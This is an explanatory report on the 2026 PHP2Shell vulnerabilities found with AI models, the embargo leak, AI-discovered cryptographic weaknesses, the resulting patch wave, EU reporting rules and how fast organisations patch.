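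Within two weeks, three teams reported a danger that PHP's own developers had been unable to demonstrate in 2024. The three discoveries were not fully independent, since Calif was using OpenAI's model and working in OpenAI's programme. But attackers can use the same models as researchers. The case also undermines a common reason for postponing a repair, that nobody knows how to exploit the flaw.

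For about ten weeks, the maintainers worked on the fixes and prepared the biggest hosting companies with help from OpenAI and others. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had broken the embargo without knowing about it. The project moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC the next day, while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its exploit.

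At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix. It had received the patch under the embargo. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he had shipped early because attacks had begun. The foundation called the early release a unilateral breach and said it had found no working public exploit.

Both may have been right. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes findings from Amazon's decoy servers, which recorded one attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, and more from 02:00 UTC on 21 October, apparently by several different attackers. Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server, or how the first attacker had learned of the flaws. Chainguard's early release protected its own customers, but it also gave attackers six hours to study the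 fix before most other people could install it.

Lorenc also said that his team had found the same flaws in one night with a leading AI model, after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris said. Chainguard also had the embargoed patch because it is a distributor, so it's hard to tell how much the hint helped. But if Lorenc's account is right, Project Zero's early notices carry more risk than they appeared to in 2025. Someone who knows that a product has a serious flaw, and that the maker has 12 weeks left to fix it, may now have enough to start searching.

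### After the release

Many site owners acted before they knew whether attacks would succeed. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) reports that Britain's government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution.

The security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day of the release. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that the company did not establish how many organisations attackers had broken into. On 24 October attackers ran their own code on a decoy server set up by Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity. The server was running the last version before the fix. By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation.

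Whittaker gives some of the credit to the embargo, which let the largest hosts prepare before the details were public. He also thinks "we got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. The computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that an attacker's requests have to reach the same "slot" on the server. This works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. By late October, Wiz had seen only a few attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against any target, although some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against several kinds of target.

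The evidence from October can't show whether the embargo or the difficulty of the exploit prevented most of the attacks. If it was the embargo, maintainers can use the same approach for the next flaw. If it was the difficulty, an easier flaw could have led to thousands of break-ins after the same leak.

Later findings were somewhat worse. In November the security company Dream reported traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government. That is a small number, but it includes only the servers that one company found. The attacker had combined PHP2Shell with an exploit for the operating system's kernel. Kernel exploits, including the ones OpenAI's agents produced in October, need an initial foothold, which PHP2Shell provides.

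The threat also hasn't ended. The maintainers released fixes for the PHP versions they still support, 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Server owners may have to upgrade PHP before they can use the official fix, and upgrading can break an old website.

### A weakness that no ordinary patch fixes

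PHP's maintainers could write a patch once they understood the danger, but in December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a problem that ordinary software updates can't solve.

On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

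Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

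According to the statement, there is no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's NCSC, agreed but also said the discovery was new and valid.

The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms with *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It uses different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI say it doesn't share the weaknesses. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, but installing the new algorithms is slow because encryption is built into websites, bank cards, phones and equipment that people rarely update. Both companies know the details and are hurrying, yet they expect their own switch to take until the first half of 2027.

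Withholding the details makes more sense here than it did for PHP. A software maker needs to know exactly what is wrong to write a patch, but a company can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms. Attackers do need to know, so in Swire's terms, publication would help them a lot and most defenders very little. Culp argued in 2001 that administrators don't need to understand a flaw to install the patch, and his argument fits this case better than it fitted the worms he was writing about.

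Secrecy still makes defenders' work harder. Since nobody has named an algorithm, a company with thousands of systems can't tell which to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check how serious the problem is. People who own bitcoin can't tell whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected.

Governments that know the details could benefit too. The NSA protects American networks, but it also intercepts foreign communications, and it could read more of them if it knew of a weakness that other countries had not yet fixed. There is no public evidence that it has used these discoveries this way, but it has kept flaws secret before. The WannaCry ransomware spread using an exploit that the NSA had developed and later lost control of. Microsoft released a patch for that flaw about two months before the outbreak, but many owners had not installed it in time.

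Other researchers may also find the weaknesses. The companies acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs". By announcing the discoveries, they have told rivals that weaknesses exist and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. But if they had said nothing, few organisations would have hurried to switch to those standards.

If the weaknesses affect message encryption, they can also expose old messages, because an intelligence agency can record encrypted traffic today and read it once it learns how. Switching algorithms protects new messages but not the recordings, which stay unreadable only as long as the method of breaking the encryption is secret or impractical.

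### When there is no quick fix

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe noted that AI researchers were borrowing the rules for disclosing software flaws in arguments over what to publish, and warned that these rules might not suit AI research. They argued that publication helps defence only under certain conditions, which software often meets and other fields may not.

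In their comparison, it matters whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. It also matters whether anyone can find a good countermeasure and get it to everybody who needs it. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines. But if researchers publish a better way of faking a person's voice, the weakness is people's habit of trusting voices, which a software update can't fix.

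Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how large these effects are in any field. Their argument still puts the burden on anyone who defends publication to explain how a fix would reach the people at risk. They did not conclude that AI researchers should keep everything secret. Some AI research is of little use to attackers, or mainly helps people build defences.

The events of 2026 suggest that this question matters as much when comparing flaws within computer security as when comparing security with AI. A large web host could patch PHP in a day. For the owner of an industrial controller that never gets updates, a newly published flaw is almost as permanent as a weakness in human judgement. The cryptographic weaknesses fall in between, because a good replacement exists but will take years to reach everyone.

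### Publishing a flaw and releasing the model

A company that uses AI to find a flaw has to decide what to publish about the flaw and, separately, who can use the model. Publishing the flaw gives attackers one method, which stops working on each machine once its owner installs the patch. Attackers can also use a released model to look for flaws that nobody has reported, and no single patch stops them from doing so.

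Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* quotes a security executive who contrasts the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox after using Claude Mythos with the 22 found by Anthropic's previous model. Publishing all 271 after the fix would do little harm to people who had updated Firefox. Giving everyone unrestricted use of the model would also expose the programs that nobody had yet checked with it.

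Keeping a flaw secret also protects users less once the model that found it is widely available. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol on PHP only weeks after the model's release, and the maintainers then had to hope for ten weeks that no attacker would try something similar. This is another reason to give software makers a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods and strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Withholding a paper would achieve little if a customer could get a model to reproduce it. The safeguards don't bind other developers, so they allow more time for the switch but don't remove the need for it.

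### The patch wave

More discoveries mean more updates to install. In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). Whitehouse blamed decades of "technical debt", old or insecure code that companies had put off repairing, and expected AI to expose much of it in a short time. He advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems, automate updates where possible, and replace products that no longer receive fixes.

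Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, about 315 a day and more than twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July, a record for a single monthly release, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches for flaws that Mythos had found. Most disclosed flaws never lead to an attack, so these figures are a better measure of the patching workload than of the danger.

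New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, had given similar advice. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), published in April, recommended frequent patching, starting with internet-facing systems. *Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, went further and told organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and therefore to watch for unusual behaviour and plan their response. It also advised taking login panels and industrial systems off the internet where possible. This is sound advice for zero-days, because organisations can't patch a flaw before a patch exists.

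Patching within hours, as the British agency advised in December, has its own risks, because a faulty update can stop a system as effectively as an attacker can. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hendrix and Faler describe outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the US aviation regulator that suggested rushed patching was breaking systems.

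If an organisation installs 20 urgent updates a month and each has a 1% chance of causing an outage, it has an 18% chance of at least one outage that month. Trying each update on a few machines first reduces the damage but takes up some of the hours available. The agency also recommends taking a system off the internet, which avoids much of this trade-off because the owner then has time to test updates properly.

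### New duties to report in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The requirement also covers products already on the market.

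It does not cover a flaw that an AI system has found but no attacker is known to have used. Most of the flaws behind the patch wave are of this kind. The act's broader duties, including fixing flaws without delay and supplying security updates, don't apply until December 2027. The act also exempts people who contribute to open-source software they don't sell, which spares volunteers more paperwork but doesn't pay for their work.

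While the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected that governments would accumulate a list of unfixed flaws. They argued that intelligence services might use the list and attackers might steal it. In exceptional cases, the final law lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it on. This limits how far the report spreads, but the team that received it still knows about the flaw. The reporting duty is too new for there to be good evidence on whether it leads to faster fixes.

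### How fast organisations patch

Organisations were far from patching within hours even before the wave of AI-found flaws arrived. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which are among the most urgent an organisation can have. Of the instances it tracked, 85% remained unpatched after 30 days, 47% after 60 days and about 8% after a year. It took about 55 days to fix half of them.

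Verizon's 2025 report found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. They fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws within the year. The figures come from companies that had their systems scanned for flaws, so organisations without a security team are probably slower.

Attackers were already faster than most organisations' patching. Google's Mandiant division estimated that, for flaws first exploited in 2023 after a patch came out, the average gap between patch and attack was five days, compared with 32 days in its previous study. This counts only flaws that attackers eventually used. Even so, if attackers need five days and a typical organisation needs a month or more, nearly all targets are still unpatched when the attacks start. AI can shorten the five days further, but this adds little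 risk for an organisation that takes 55 days to patch, because it is already exposed for most of that time.

PHP2Shell showed that patching can be much faster when one company does it for many owners. By 22 October, a day after the release, the hosting company DreamHost had installed the fixes across its whole network, so its customers didn't have to read a warning, understand it or find the right server. Someone who runs an unsupported version of PHP on their own machine has to do all of that, and their quickest safe step may be to take the site offline until they can upgrade PHP.
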